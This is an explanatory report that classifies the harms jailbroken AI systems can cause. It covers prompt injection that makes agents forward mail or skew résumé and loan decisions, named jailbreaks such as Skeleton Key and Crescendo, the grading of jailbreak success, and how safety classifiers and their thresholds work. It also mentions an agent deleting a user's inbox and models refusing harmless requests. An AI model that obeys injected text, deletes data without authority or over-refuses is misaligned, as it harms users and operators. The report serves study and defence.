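# Classes of harm from jailbroken AI systems: data exfiltration, ransomware generation, policy circumvention and decision subversion

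## What a jailbreak is and why its harm varies

A jailbreak is an input or series of inputs that makes an AI system's guardrails fail. A guardrail is any measure, inside the AI model or around it, meant to stop the system from producing or doing something. Ho's *Safeguarding AI against ‘jailbreaks’ and other prompt attacks* traces the word "jailbreak" to smartphones, whose owners broke them out of a manufacturer's "jail" of restrictions.

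The results of a jailbreak range from trivial to serious. In an April 2024 post, Microsoft put a chatbot that talks like a pirate at the mild end and detailed instructions for illegal activities at the serious end. Two months later, the company published a classification that separates security risks, such as stolen data and ransomware (software that locks a victim's files so an attacker can demand payment), from responsible-AI risks, such as violent content or a loan decision that an attacker controls. Which of these harms a jailbreak can cause depends largely on how the operator built the system around the model.

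### The parts of an AI application

A language model is a large set of numerical weights that takes in text and produces more text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The provider, the company that makes the model, trains it on an enormous body of writing and then on smaller sets of examples, some of which train it to refuse dangerous requests. The operator, the organisation that builds the model into a product, adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that might, for example, restrict a bank's chatbot to questions about banking. The user's words come after the system prompt.

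Many applications also add text to the model's input that neither the operator nor the user wrote. For example, a user may ask for a summary of a web page, or the application may search a document store for material relevant to a question, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation.

An AI system that uses tools to take actions, as well as producing text, is called an agent. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, gives the example of a user who wants a meeting with two colleagues. Ordinary software called the agent wrapper sends the model the request and a list of the available tools with descriptions. The model produces specially structured text that names a calendar-checking tool. The wrapper detects this text, runs the tool and returns the result to the model without notifying the user. The model then names a tool that creates invitations,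 and the user gets a reply only after the wrapper has run that tool too.

The model produces only text in every case. Rescorla concludes that a harmful action by an agent and a harmful sentence from a chatbot are essentially the same problem of incorrect output, except that the agent's output goes to a tool instead of a reader.

Guardrails sit at several points in this structure. Refusal training is encoded in the model's weights, and the operator's rules are written in the system prompt. Filters separate from the main model, many of them AI models themselves, check text on its way in or out. Microsoft's Prompt Shields, for instance, can scan both what the user types and what the tools return. Ordinary access controls determine which files and accounts the tools can reach. Clever wording can defeat guardrails that interpret language but not access controls that check credentials, although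 those controls protect only what the operator has placed behind them.

### Why a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

The model receives all of its input as a single stream of tokens. The application puts markers between the system prompt, the user's message and any retrieved document, but the markers are tokens in the same stream.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this with SQL injection, an older database weakness. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a field on a web page and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep commands and values apart so that the database engine can never execute a value. A language model has no equivalent separation, because it only predicts the next token from the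 text so far. If a recruiter's system instructs a model to score a CV, and the CV contains hidden text instructing the model to approve the candidate, the model has no built-in rule for which instruction counts. David C calls such a system an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a component with high privileges that an attacker with low privileges can steer into using them on the attacker's behalf.

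There is also a mathematical argument that no amount of training will close the gap completely. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, start from the vectors, or lists of numbers, by which a model represents text internally. Suppose an observer sees one such vector and has to guess whether the text behind it came from a trusted or an untrusted source, each being equally likely. The lowest error rate that any method can achieve is

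½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two populations of vectors lie. It runs from 0, when the populations are identical, to 1, when they do not overlap at all. Perfect sorting therefore requires zero overlap. At the model's input layer some overlap is certain, since the word "write" has the same vector in a system prompt as in a stranger's email. Pant and colleagues add that training covers a finite number of examples, while an attacker can encode the same content in endlessly many ways. They conclude that nothing inside the shared pipeline can guarantee that decisions such as refusing a request or authorising a tool depend only on what the text means.

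In their proof, Pant and colleagues assume rather than derive the overlap deeper in the model, where each vector also reflects the surrounding text. Readers can also infer little from the absence of a guarantee about how often attacks succeed in practice. The theorem doesn't cover systems in which a separate program, beyond the model's control, decides whether a tool may run.

Experiments suggest that the assumption about the deeper layers is fair. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) wrapped identical passages of neutral web text in different role labels, such as user and tool output, and trained simple classifiers to recover the label from the model's internal activity. Since the passages were the same, the classifiers could learn only the effect of the label. The team then tested text that sounded like a user but was labelled as tool output, and the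 classifiers mostly identified it as user text. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the attacks succeeded 2% of the time where this confusion was lowest and 70% of the time where it was highest. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) nonetheless describes delimiters and role labels as useful engineering practice, though not a hard security boundary.

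Jailbreaks can also succeed without any confusion about sources. Users are entitled to give instructions, so a model that always identified the user correctly could still comply with a request it should have refused. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Russinovich, Salem and colleagues trace this weakness to training. The text a model learns language from inevitably includes unsavoury material, and the later safety training works only on inputs reasonably close to its examples. A long or odd conversation can be too different from those examples. Harm also has what they call a ragged boundary, because detailed information about weapons may be suitable in a history lesson and dangerous elsewhere.

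### Two families of jailbreak

In a direct jailbreak, the attacker is the system's own user, who writes the input to get more from the system than the rules allow. The people harmed are the operator whose rules fail, the provider, or whoever is affected by what the user does next.

In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who hides instructions in material that the system will process, such as an email, a shared document or a web page. Microsoft (2025) describes the user as the victim. The user has asked for something innocent, but the injected instructions can take effect with the user's permissions. The victim may also be an organisation, such as an employer that gets a false ranking because a job applicant hid text in a résumé. Ho reports that direct jailbreaks are better known but indirect attacks carry the greater risk, because they can give an outsider access to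 privileged information.

Writers disagree on the vocabulary. In its June 2024 post, Microsoft counts both families as jailbreaks and uses "authorized operator" to mean the person using the system, not the organisation that built it. Six months later, Ho used "jailbreak" only for direct attacks. Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about these attacks, complained that people keep saying "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), in a survey of attacks on agents, distinguish how an attack enters from what it is meant to achieve. They count an injection as a jailbreak only if it bypasses an explicit safety policy, so one that merely diverts an agent from its task does not count. Microsoft's broader usage is more practical for classifying harm, since an employer with a corrupted shortlist has the same problem whether or not the hidden text bypassed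 an explicit safety policy.

Both families involve someone trying to make the system misbehave, but a lot of misbehaviour happens without such a person. A model may recall a fact correctly 99 times and get it wrong the hundredth, which is a hallucination. Rescorla cites an agent that started deleting all the messages of its user, a Meta employee who works on AI safety, though nobody had attacked it. Neither case is a jailbreak, although losing an inbox is just as harmful when no attacker caused it.

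Some cases are hard to classify as jailbreaks. Systems sometimes refuse harmless requests, and a user who rephrases one until it works may not know that a rule was blocking it. Russinovich and colleagues also describe what they call an unintentional indirect prompt injection, in which a customer-service model receives an internal price list so that it can quote one customer a discount, then includes the whole list in its reply. This seems closer to an ordinary error because no attacker is involved, though it results from the same confusion of instructions and data as a deliberate injection.

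### Severity follows consequence

Microsoft's central claim in the June 2024 post is that "jailbreaks should not have an incident severity of their own". A jailbreak is a technique, and on this view the harm comes from whatever the failed guardrail was preventing. Microsoft treated an incident as more severe if it leads to automated actions or produces content that people other than the user can see. By the same reasoning, harmful content shown only to the user who asked for it is an isolated and limited incident.

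The harm from a jailbreak depends heavily on the surrounding system. Suppose an attacker sends an email with a hidden instruction to find the recipient's password-reset messages and forward them. If the recipient pastes the email into a plain chatbot and asks for a summary, the chatbot can't search the mailbox or send anything. Even if the jailbreak works completely, the only result is an odd summary. But if the recipient asks an agent with access to the mailbox, the agent could search the mail with the recipient's credentials and send the contents to the attacker, as Microsoft described in its April 2024 post. David C's general rule is that the worst case is whatever would happen if the attacker were given the tools directly.

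The attack has the same wording in both cases and gets past the same guardrail, which is the model's training to ignore instructions inside documents. Microsoft wrote in one place that severity depends on the guardrail and in another that it depends on the consequence of the whole event. The example favours the second account. It also shows why the final reply is a poor guide to what went wrong. In tests on agents, Mia and colleagues found that planning, memory and tool use could remain unsafe even when a filter had cleaned up the answer the user saw.

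The principle also applies to indirect prompt injection. A document is included in the input to influence the output, and Microsoft treats an injection as a vulnerability only when that influence has a security impact, such as leaked data or an action the user did not intend.

Microsoft's assumption that content shown to one user does limited harm is less convincing. It holds for an insult, but the harm from a working weapon recipe occurs later and elsewhere, so the size of the audience is a bad measure of it.

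### What a model can do and what it is willing to do

On 26 June 2024, Microsoft described a direct jailbreak it called Skeleton Key. That April and May, it had tested the jailbreak on seven models from six providers, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Meta's Llama 3, with requests about subjects including explosives, bioweapons, self-harm and racism. All seven complied fully, adding only a warning to the output. GPT-4 resisted when the attack came through ordinary user input. Microsoft attributed this to the model's separation of system messages from user requests.

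According to Microsoft, Skeleton Key, a jailbreak that defeats nearly every content rule in a model, does not by itself open another user's data, take over the system or carry information out of it. Microsoft described any jailbreak as narrowing the gap between what a model can do, given the user's credentials, and what its training and instructions normally permit. In April, it had similarly said that Crescendo, a jailbreak that works through gradually escalating requests, defeated content filtering but did not directly threaten other users' privacy.

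The data a jailbreak can expose depends on how the application controls access. If ordinary software checks each file request against the user's permissions, a jailbroken model still receives only that user's files. The argument therefore depends largely on the condition "given the user's credentials." An operator could instead connect a customer-service model to every customer's records and rely on a sentence in the system prompt to keep it to the right account. The model would then have access to other customers' data, and a direct jailbreak could expose it.

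### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Computer security typically describes an attack's damage by which of three properties it harms. Confidentiality means that information reaches only those entitled to it. Integrity means that data and systems remain correct and change only in authorised ways. Availability means that they work when people need them. According to the OECD's summary, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sorts the goals of attackers on AI systems by nearly the same three properties: availability, integrity and privacy.

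An email containing injected instructions can threaten confidentiality, integrity or availability. It breaches confidentiality if it makes the agent forward private messages, and integrity if it makes the agent alter a record or send a message in the user's name. Hidden text in a résumé that changes the applicant's score also breaches integrity. Hidden commands can threaten availability too, and Microsoft's documentation for Prompt Shields lists some that make a model unusable to its user or block one of its functions.

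This scheme fits badly when a system gives a user the bomb-building instructions they asked for, because no data has leaked, no record has changed and the service is still running. If integrity were defined to cover any departure from the operator's rules, the pirate impression would count as a security failure too.

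## The line between security harms and responsible-AI harms

In its June 2024 post, Microsoft gave ten examples of what can follow from a jailbreak, in two lists. It headed one of them "AI safety and security risks":

- unauthorised access to data
- exfiltration of sensitive data (moving it out to someone not entitled to it)
- model evasion
- generating ransomware
- circumventing individual policies or compliance systems

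It headed the other "Responsible AI risks":

- content that violates policies, such as harmful, offensive or violent material
- access to dangerous capabilities, such as usable instructions for a crime
- subversion of decision-making systems, such as making a loan or hiring system produce the decisions an attacker wants
- misbehaviour that would look bad in the news or in a screenshot
- infringement of intellectual property

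Microsoft did not define model evasion. Researchers usually use "evasion" to mean altering an input so that a model misclassifies it. Vassilev and colleagues mention stop signs that a vision system classified as speed limit signs.

Microsoft also gave no rule for deciding where a risk belongs, and some entries overlap. A jailbroken model that writes ransomware, a tool for crime, has also given its user a dangerous capability. A chatbot that breaks its operator's rules by producing a violent threat has violated a content policy, which is a responsible-AI risk, and has arguably circumvented a policy, which is a security risk. Microsoft offered the lists only as examples, so some overlap is forgivable, but classifying a new incident still requires a rule. Two of Microsoft's own placements are hard to explain. It counts ransomware as a security risk but instructions for other crimes as a responsible-AI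 risk, and it counts an attacker's control of a loan decision as a responsible-AI problem.

The labels are too inconsistent to help much. The heading of the security list includes the word "safety", but a year later Microsoft used "safety" for responsible-AI harms. In conference slides, Bryan (2024), who later led Microsoft's classification of agent failures, listed "Privacy & Security" as one of six principles for AI, alongside fairness and transparency. The slides also divide possible impacts into three areas instead of two: the security of the model, the security of the application around it, and responsible AI.

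### Which security property fails

Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents*, from April 2025, contains the criterion that the 2024 post lacks. A security failure is a loss of an AI system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. A safety failure affects the responsible implementation of AI and often harms users or society. Microsoft's example of a safety failure is a system that gives some users worse service than others without being told to.

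Stolen data fits the criterion easily because it is a loss of confidentiality. Ransomware fits poorly, as do bomb-making instructions, because nothing happens to the chatbot itself. The ransomware later locks someone else's files on a different computer. Widening the criterion to include damage to any computer would make ransomware a security harm and still exclude bomb-making instructions. But it would also include instructions for breaking into a company's network, and Microsoft's entry on dangerous capabilities makes no exception for computer crime.

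The loan decision is a worse fit. Vassilev and colleagues define an integrity violation as an attack that makes a system perform badly at its intended task and produce output that serves the attacker's aims. An attacker-controlled loan approval meets both conditions. It also resembles Microsoft's 2025 example of a security failure, in which an attacker alters the system's intent.

The full version of the 2025 classification, *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* by Bryan, Severi and colleagues, lists "incorrect decision-making" as a possible effect of failures and assigns it to neither security nor safety. Under this approach, a wrong loan decision can result from a security failure, such as hidden text that changes the decision, or from a safety failure, such as a model misjudging the applicant because of biased data. Microsoft's 2024 entry names only the effect, although the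 words "attacker-controlled" imply a cause.

A more basic difficulty is that integrity cannot separate the two lists. In *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) argue that, from a security perspective, the guardrail is itself a critical property of the system, so an attack that breaks it is a security failure whatever the output is worth. They are responding to critics who say jailbreaks matter little because the bomb-making advice they produce is too naive to use. This is a good reason to study jailbreaks before models become more dangerous, but it makes every entry on both lists an integrity failure, because each involves a broken guardrail.

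### Whether the attacker crosses an access boundary

An access boundary is a point where ordinary software checks whether someone may read, change or run something. Microsoft noted that an attacker using Skeleton Key must already have legitimate access to the model. A direct jailbreak that only changes the model's answer therefore doesn't cross an access boundary.

This explains the loan decision quite well. The applicant was entitled to apply, and the lender meant its system to read the application. Nobody opened a file or an account without permission, and only the result is illegitimate. Microsoft also places offensive content and embarrassing screenshots on the responsible-AI side.

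Data exfiltration is a security harm, even when no check fails. An agent hijacked by an injected email uses the recipient's own credentials, so it passes every check, and the breach occurs only when private messages reach the attacker. A useful criterion for security harms therefore has to cover where the information ended up as well as whether a check failed.

Ransomware is again hard to classify, because writing it crosses no boundary but using it usually does. If that later crossing makes ransomware a security harm, then instructions for taking over a stranger's bank account should count as one too, since following them also crosses a boundary. Microsoft's wording would make those instructions a responsible-AI risk. Model evasion could belong in either category. A misread stop sign gives nobody access to anything, but Vassilev and colleagues also mention people whose glasses caused a system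 to misidentify them in high-security settings. If that system controls a door, the glasses let someone through it.

Microsoft's responsible-AI list also uses the word "access", in its entry on dangerous capabilities. If a model's refusal training counted as an access boundary, every successful jailbreak would cross one. The criterion only works if a boundary means a check on someone's identity or permissions, and excludes a model's tendency to decline certain requests.

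So counting damage to outside computers can explain why ransomware is on the security list, but it misclassifies the loan decision. Looking for an access boundary explains only the loan decision of the two.

### Who is harmed

A jailbreak can harm the user, the operator or an outsider, and both of Microsoft's lists include harms to all three. On the security list, a stolen email harms the user, a bypassed compliance check harms the operator, and ransomware harms an outsider. On the responsible-AI list, offensive text that a stranger injects into a summary harms the user who reads it. An embarrassing screenshot harms the operator. Weapon instructions and copied artwork harm outsiders.

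Sorting harms by victim would produce quite different lists. It would group ransomware with weapon instructions, because in both cases the person who asks is the attacker and other people are at risk.

A manipulated decision often has several victims. Hidden text in a résumé can mislead the employer and deprive a better applicant of the job. If an attacker gets a loan they cannot repay, the lender loses money. If the attacker instead makes a competitor's application fail, they harm an outsider, and the lender may never notice.

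### Who has to respond

The remaining possibility is that the lists follow the way Microsoft divides its work. Ho says the Microsoft Security Response Center researches and monitors attacks and manages the programmes that pay outsiders to report vulnerabilities. Microsoft has also described what happens after its AI Red Team, staff who attack the company's own products to find weaknesses, finds an issue. A Responsible AI Measurement Team evaluates how much of a threat the issue might be, and other specialists then address it.

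Of the four criteria, this one comes closest to explaining both awkward placements. Security staff already deal with ransomware and can tell working malware from broken code, but they have no special knowledge of explosives. People who work on responsible AI have long dealt with fairness in lending and hiring, so a bad loan decision would naturally go to them even if an attacker had caused it. However, Microsoft has not given this explanation, and its account of the red team's work describes issues going to the measurement team first, with no separate route for security issues.

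The criterion is also circular as a rule for classifying new incidents, because an organisation has to classify an incident before it can decide who should respond. Who responds would vary between organisations too. A bank might send a manipulated loan to its fraud department, while a small company might have one engineer who handles everything.

Even at Microsoft, the loan case would need both security and responsible-AI staff. Security staff would have to find out how the attacker's text entered the system and whether other applications contain it, while responsible-AI staff reviewed the decisions the system made in the meantime and corrected the unfair ones.

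### How other classifications divide the field

Many writers separate safety from security by intent. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) assigns unintentional failures to safety and deliberate attacks to security, and Rescorla describes a similar division as conventional. Almost everything on both of Microsoft's lists would then be a security risk, because jailbreaks are normally deliberate. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* acknowledges that misuse is hard to place in either category. Qi and colleagues describe another case that is hard to classify, in which casual users provoke a system out of curiosity or for amusement. They cite Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that failed this way in 2016.

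Qi and colleagues prefer to ask what needs protection. They define safety as preventing the system from harming the world, and security as protecting the system from attackers. Both can apply to the same event. An attacker compromises some property of the system, which then behaves abnormally and causes damage outside it. The compromise is a security failure, and the damage is a safety matter. For example, an applicant's hidden text compromises the lender's system, and the resulting decision harms the lender or another applicant. On this view, the loan belongs on both lists, because each covers a different part of what happened.

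The distinction also affects how organisations estimate risk. Qi and colleagues explain that accidents tend to occur at fairly stable rates, so past data can show how often to expect them. Attackers, however, adapt, and one who knows how to trigger a fault can cause it every time, even if it would occur by accident only once in a million uses. A lender that has measured its system's ordinary error rate has learned little about how the system will handle an application written to deceive it.

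In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (2025), Hoffmann, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), identified six mechanisms of harm using more than 200 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near misses. She then checked her categories against a random sample of 200. Three of the mechanisms are intentional: systems designed to do harm, misuse of ordinary systems, and attacks on AI systems. The other three are AI failures, failures of human oversight, and harm from using a working system in the wrong setting.

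In misuse, the system's user intends the harm. Hoffmann's examples include malware written with ChatGPT and hateful imitations of celebrities' voices, so she has no separate category for computer crime. She classifies jailbreaking as an attack on an AI system, but adds that people often carry out such attacks to misuse a model. A jailbreak that produces ransomware therefore belongs to both categories: it is an attack because it broke the guardrail, and misuse because of what the user did with the result. The database depends on journalism and probably overrepresents attention-grabbing cases, so it is better evidence that these mechanisms exist than of how common each one is.

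Vassilev and colleagues add a fourth goal for generative AI, misuse enablement, to the goals of availability, integrity and privacy. In misuse enablement, the attacker gets around restrictions that the system's owner has placed on its use. The bomb-making instructions can be classified here without stretching the meaning of integrity. The category covers every kind of misuse because, they say, the same techniques often work against different models and for different harmful purposes, so a classification of attacks does not need to specify the purpose. Their index lists prompt injection under all four goals. NIST's page for the report still lists the March 2025 edition as final, with a corrected file from that April and an error marked for a future revision.

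A larger project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tried to combine the existing classifications. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, extracted 777 risks from 43 documents for the first version of their database. They could not fit everything into one scheme because some documents classified the causes of harm and others classified the hazards themselves, so they built two. One records whether a human or an AI system caused the harm, whether it was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment. The other sorts risks into seven domains with 23 subdomains. Microsoft's lists also mix different kinds of category within ten entries. Model evasion is a method of attack, ransomware is a product, and infringement of intellectual property is a legal consequence.

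The table below applies five classifications to the same four cases: an injected email that steals a user's messages, a direct jailbreak that produces ransomware, another that produces weapon instructions, and a loan application with hidden text that changes the decision. Only Microsoft discusses the exact loan case, so the other four placements of it follow from each work's definitions.

| Classification | Stolen email | Ransomware | Weapon instructions | Manipulated loan |
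|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2024 | Security | Security | Responsible AI | Responsible AI |
| Vassilev and colleagues | Privacy compromise | Misuse enablement | Misuse enablement | Integrity violation |
| Hoffmann | Attack on an AI system | Misuse | Misuse | Attack on an AI system |
| Slattery and colleagues | Privacy and security | Malicious actors and misuse | Malicious actors and misuse | Privacy and security |
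| Rescorla | Risk from external data | Risk from users | Risk from users | Risk from external data |

The other four all put ransomware in the same category as weapon instructions, and none puts the manipulated loan there. They treat ransomware and weapon instructions as things a user obtains from a model, while the stolen email and the loan result from attacks on a system that someone else relies on. The loan's placement is somewhat debatable in Slattery and colleagues' scheme, because its misuse domain also includes using AI to gain an advantage through fraud.

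*LLM Harms* (Chen, Atkinson and colleagues, 2025) gives some support to Microsoft's treatment of the loan. It sorts harms by the stage of a model's development and use, with high-stakes decisions under downstream applications and security and privacy attacks under misuse. The consequences of a bad lending decision would therefore fall under a different heading from the attack that caused it.

### Keeping two lists or sorting by attacker, victim and function

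The best reason to keep two lists is that people who work on security and people who work on safety tend to overlook each other's problems. Qi and colleagues describe a US research programme on safe learning systems that excluded work on securing those systems against adversaries. They also imagine academics who call for "AI safety" rules and mean to include attacks, while policymakers understand safety more narrowly and write rules that leave attacks out. A company that recorded only stolen data and malware could similarly treat a manipulated hiring system as someone else's concern. If it kept both lists, its staff would at least know that such cases count.

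The two kinds of work also need different skills. Qi and colleagues associate security with anticipating an opponent who adapts, and safety with understanding how a system's behaviour affects society. A third advantage of Microsoft's lists is speed, because whoever discovers an incident can usually see what came out of the system, such as a leaked file or a strange decision, well before anyone knows who caused it. Even with published reports to work from, Hoffmann found that outsiders often cannot tell whether someone misused an existing model or built one for a harmful purpose.

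The argument for sorting by attacker, victim and system function is that these facts determine what an organisation should do. If a user has jailbroken a chatbot to write malware, the provider can suspend that user's account. If a stranger's email has hijacked a user's agent, suspending the account punishes the victim. Hoffmann separates her mechanisms for much the same reason, because each requires action against a different party. Rescorla organises security risks by whether they come from users, model providers, or external systems and data. An organisation that knows the victim also knows who needs a warning and who may be owed a new decision.

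The type of harm also depends on what the system does, as Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) shows. When a simple chatbot reveals its system prompt, the damage is mostly to the operator's reputation. When an agent reveals the names of its tools, the layout of its memory or the conditions under which it asks for human approval, an attacker can use those details to plan the next step. On the 2024 lists, the chatbot's leak looks like embarrassing misbehaviour and the agent's looks like unauthorised access to data. Rescorla cites advice from OWASP, which publishes software security guidance, that operators should not treat a system prompt as a secret. Following that advice limits the damage from a leaked prompt, but an agent's other internal details can still help an attacker.

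Dividing harms into two lists can hide the fact that a single entry includes attacks needing different defences. Microsoft's entry on decision-making, for example, covers both an applicant who plants text in a loan application and a loan officer who jailbreaks the bank's own assistant to approve a friend's loan. The bank could address the applicant's attack by limiting how far text from an application can influence the decision. That would do little about the loan officer, who is an authorised user, so requiring a second person's approval would be a better defence there.

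Sorting incidents by attacker, victim and function also has drawbacks. One incident can have several victims, the attacker may never be identified, and two kinds of attacker, three kinds of victim and many system functions produce too many combinations for each to have its own team. This scheme also groups ransomware with weapon instructions, although different experts are needed to judge whether each would work. A reasonable compromise is to use Microsoft's lists to decide who looks at an incident first, and to record the attacker, victim and function as they become known. The manipulated loan could then stay on the responsible-AI list, as long as recording a third-party attack also brings in the security team.

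## Harmful content and dangerous instructions

In the simplest direct jailbreak, a user gets a chatbot to write text it should refuse to write, and only that user sees it. Any harm must come from the text itself or from what the user does with it.

### Who each kind of output harms

Offensive content, such as a racist joke or a graphic story, does little harm to a user who worked to get it, but it harms the people it targets if the user posts it or sends it to them.

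Usable instructions for a serious crime mainly endanger other people, but the likely victim of self-harm instructions is the person who jailbroke the system.

Embarrassing output harms the operator only once other people see it. If a user coaxes a shop's assistant into recommending a competitor, the shop loses nothing until a screenshot spreads. The user can crop out the messages that led to the recommendation, so the audience may not know that it took a jailbreak.

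Copying protected work, such as a chapter of a novel, may infringe the owner's rights even if the user never shares the copy. The publisher loses at most one sale if the user keeps the copy private, but the loss grows if the user distributes it.

Graders therefore have to look for different things in each kind of output. *SceneJailEval*, by Jiang, Li and colleagues, assigns each response to one of 14 scenarios and then selects the grading criteria for that scenario. Factual accuracy matters much more for violent crime instructions than for hate speech, because instructions that don't work are less dangerous. For sexual content, the system considers how explicit the text is, which separates pornography from medical or educational material.

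### From a bypass to a real-world act

*Expected Harm* (Chen, Tam et al., 2026) divides the path to harm into four stages: the jailbreak gets past the safeguards, the model provides useful information, the user carries out the instructions, and the harm occurs. The path can end at any stage. A model may agree to help and then offer only generalities, or the user may lack the money, skill or equipment to continue.

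Chen and colleagues measured the gap between the first two stages in Llama 3.2 3B, a small model. With no special attack, harmful requests from a standard test set had a success rate of 0.28, but the model's answers scored only 0.05 on a measure of whether they contained specific, actionable information.

For the later stages, they propose a formula:

Expected harm = severity × probability that the user carries out the act, given the model's response

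Chen and colleagues estimate the probability from the difficulty of acting, which covers expertise, equipment, time and legality, on a scale from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very difficult). Harmful requests in two large collections of real conversations had average difficulty scores of 1.35 and 1.13, and requests in standard safety tests scored about 1.47 times as high. The tests therefore contain more difficult crimes than people usually ask about. The models also refused difficult crimes more reliably than easy ones of similar severity, which the researchers consider a miscalibration.

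That conclusion depends heavily on the scales. Severity also runs from 1 to 5, so a catastrophe counts only five times as much as a minor harm. A provider has good reason to refuse very reliably to help with a biological attack that could kill thousands of people, even though few users could carry it out.

### Why yes-or-no scoring overstates severity

Most studies report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in a test that achieve the attacker's goal. This rate depends on how the grader defines success. Early studies often counted as a success any reply that did not open with a stock refusal phrase.

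*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automated graders with human judgments. One of its two datasets held 330 replies that GPT-4o mini produced under eight attacks. None was a refusal, but human reviewers judged only 73 to be successful jailbreaks. A grader that counted every non-refusal as a success would have reported about four and a half times as many as the reviewers did.

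Better graders reduce the problem but don't remove it. The JailbreakBench grader, which asks a language model for one overall verdict, agreed with the human labels on 85.5% of these replies. Most of the replies were failures, though, and only 64.7% of those it called successful were. JADES, which breaks the harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each, had the highest agreement, at 95.2%. The team behind a rival grader assembled the dataset, so it was not designed to favor JADES.

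The measured rate of harmful output also depends on the judge. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), five AI models from different companies judged the same 6,840 jailbreak attempts. The share they labelled harmful ranged from 20.0% for the strictest judge to 66.5% for the most lenient. The study counted a jailbreak only if at least four of the five agreed. This rule excludes many borderline cases, but four judges with the same bias can still outvote the strictest one.

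A yes-or-no judgment, even an accurate one, gives a rude limerick and a working poison recipe the same score. Jiang and colleagues' system adds a harm score based on how authentic and specific the content is, how severe the consequences could be and how many people they could affect. Experts' rankings determine the weight of each factor in each scenario. This is more informative than a yes, but a weighted score could still be fairly high for a detailed recipe that is wrong and therefore useless.

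### How much ability a jailbroken model keeps

A jailbreak can also make a model worse at the task the attacker wants done. Many jailbreaks disguise the request, and handling the disguise can reduce the quality of the answer, a loss researchers call the jailbreak tax. This loss was large in some earlier tests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under another.

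Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, studied the tax across five Claude models. The Anthropic team collected 28 jailbreaks, mostly from experienced testers who had attacked deployed safeguards, and applied them to multiple-choice questions from five benchmarks that mainly test biology. Because each question has a known answer, the team could measure accuracy without judging how dangerous a reply was. For each jailbreak and benchmark, it tried ten ways of prompting the model and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would.

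Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal performance when jailbroken. Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost only 7.7% at its maximum reasoning effort and still outperformed Sonnet 4.5 without a jailbreak on every benchmark. Losses were larger on tasks that required more reasoning, averaging 21.8% across all models on the benchmark with the most reasoning and 12.0% on the one with the least. In a preliminary test on an agentic task, a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusal training lost 40%.

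Mu's results suggest that many apparent jailbreaks produce nothing useful, while Zhu and colleagues' suggest that a strong model answers nearly as well as usual when jailbroken. Part of this difference is probably due to the models, since GPT-4o mini is much weaker than Opus 4.6. Zhu and colleagues recommend that providers stop relying on poor output as a protection. However, their questions test knowledge and reasoning, and a correct multiple-choice answer does not show that a model can write a procedure an amateur could follow.

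### How safety classifiers work

A safety classifier is an AI filter that blocks inputs or outputs it classifies as dangerous. It only has to recognise a dangerous exchange, so it can be smaller than the model it protects.

Anthropic trains "constitutional classifiers", mainly to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The constitution is a set of rules in ordinary language. As Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains, the rules might allow help with college chemistry homework but forbid help with making the most tightly controlled chemicals. Anthropic trains the classifiers on artificial examples generated from these rules.

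The first version, from 2025, used one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. Each checked only half of the exchange, and testers found ways to make a harmful answer seem harmless without its question. The newer version uses an exchange classifier, which checks the answer alongside the question as the model writes and can stop the answer partway through.

Running a second language model on every conversation is expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues added a cheap first stage called a linear probe. As the main model processes each token, it produces thousands of internal numbers, or activations. The probe multiplies each one by a learned weight and turns the total into an estimated probability of harm:

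p(harm) = σ(W · ψ + b)

Here ψ is the list of activations, W is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. The probe needs almost no extra computation because the main model has already computed the activations. The system also averages the probe's scores over recent tokens so that one odd word doesn't trigger it.

When the probe's score is high enough, a second classifier, built from Claude Haiku 4.5, examines the exchange. The final score weights the probe at 0.55 and the second classifier at 0.45. The user gets a refusal only if this combined score is also too high, so a false alarm from the probe usually only adds some computation. The probe can therefore be set to flag exchanges quite readily. In a month of real traffic, it sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage.

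### Choosing a threshold

The classifier outputs a score, and the provider has to choose the threshold above which the system blocks an exchange. A lower threshold blocks more attacks but also more legitimate requests. In most of their experiments, Cunningham and colleagues first fixed the effect on legitimate users by choosing the threshold at which a classifier would refuse 0.1% of a public collection of real conversations. They then measured how many attacks got through.

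Dangerous requests are rare, which makes false alarms hard to avoid. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 is a serious attempt to get weapon instructions. A classifier that blocks 0.05% of all traffic will stop 50 of those 100,000 conversations, and at least 49 of the 50 will be innocent.

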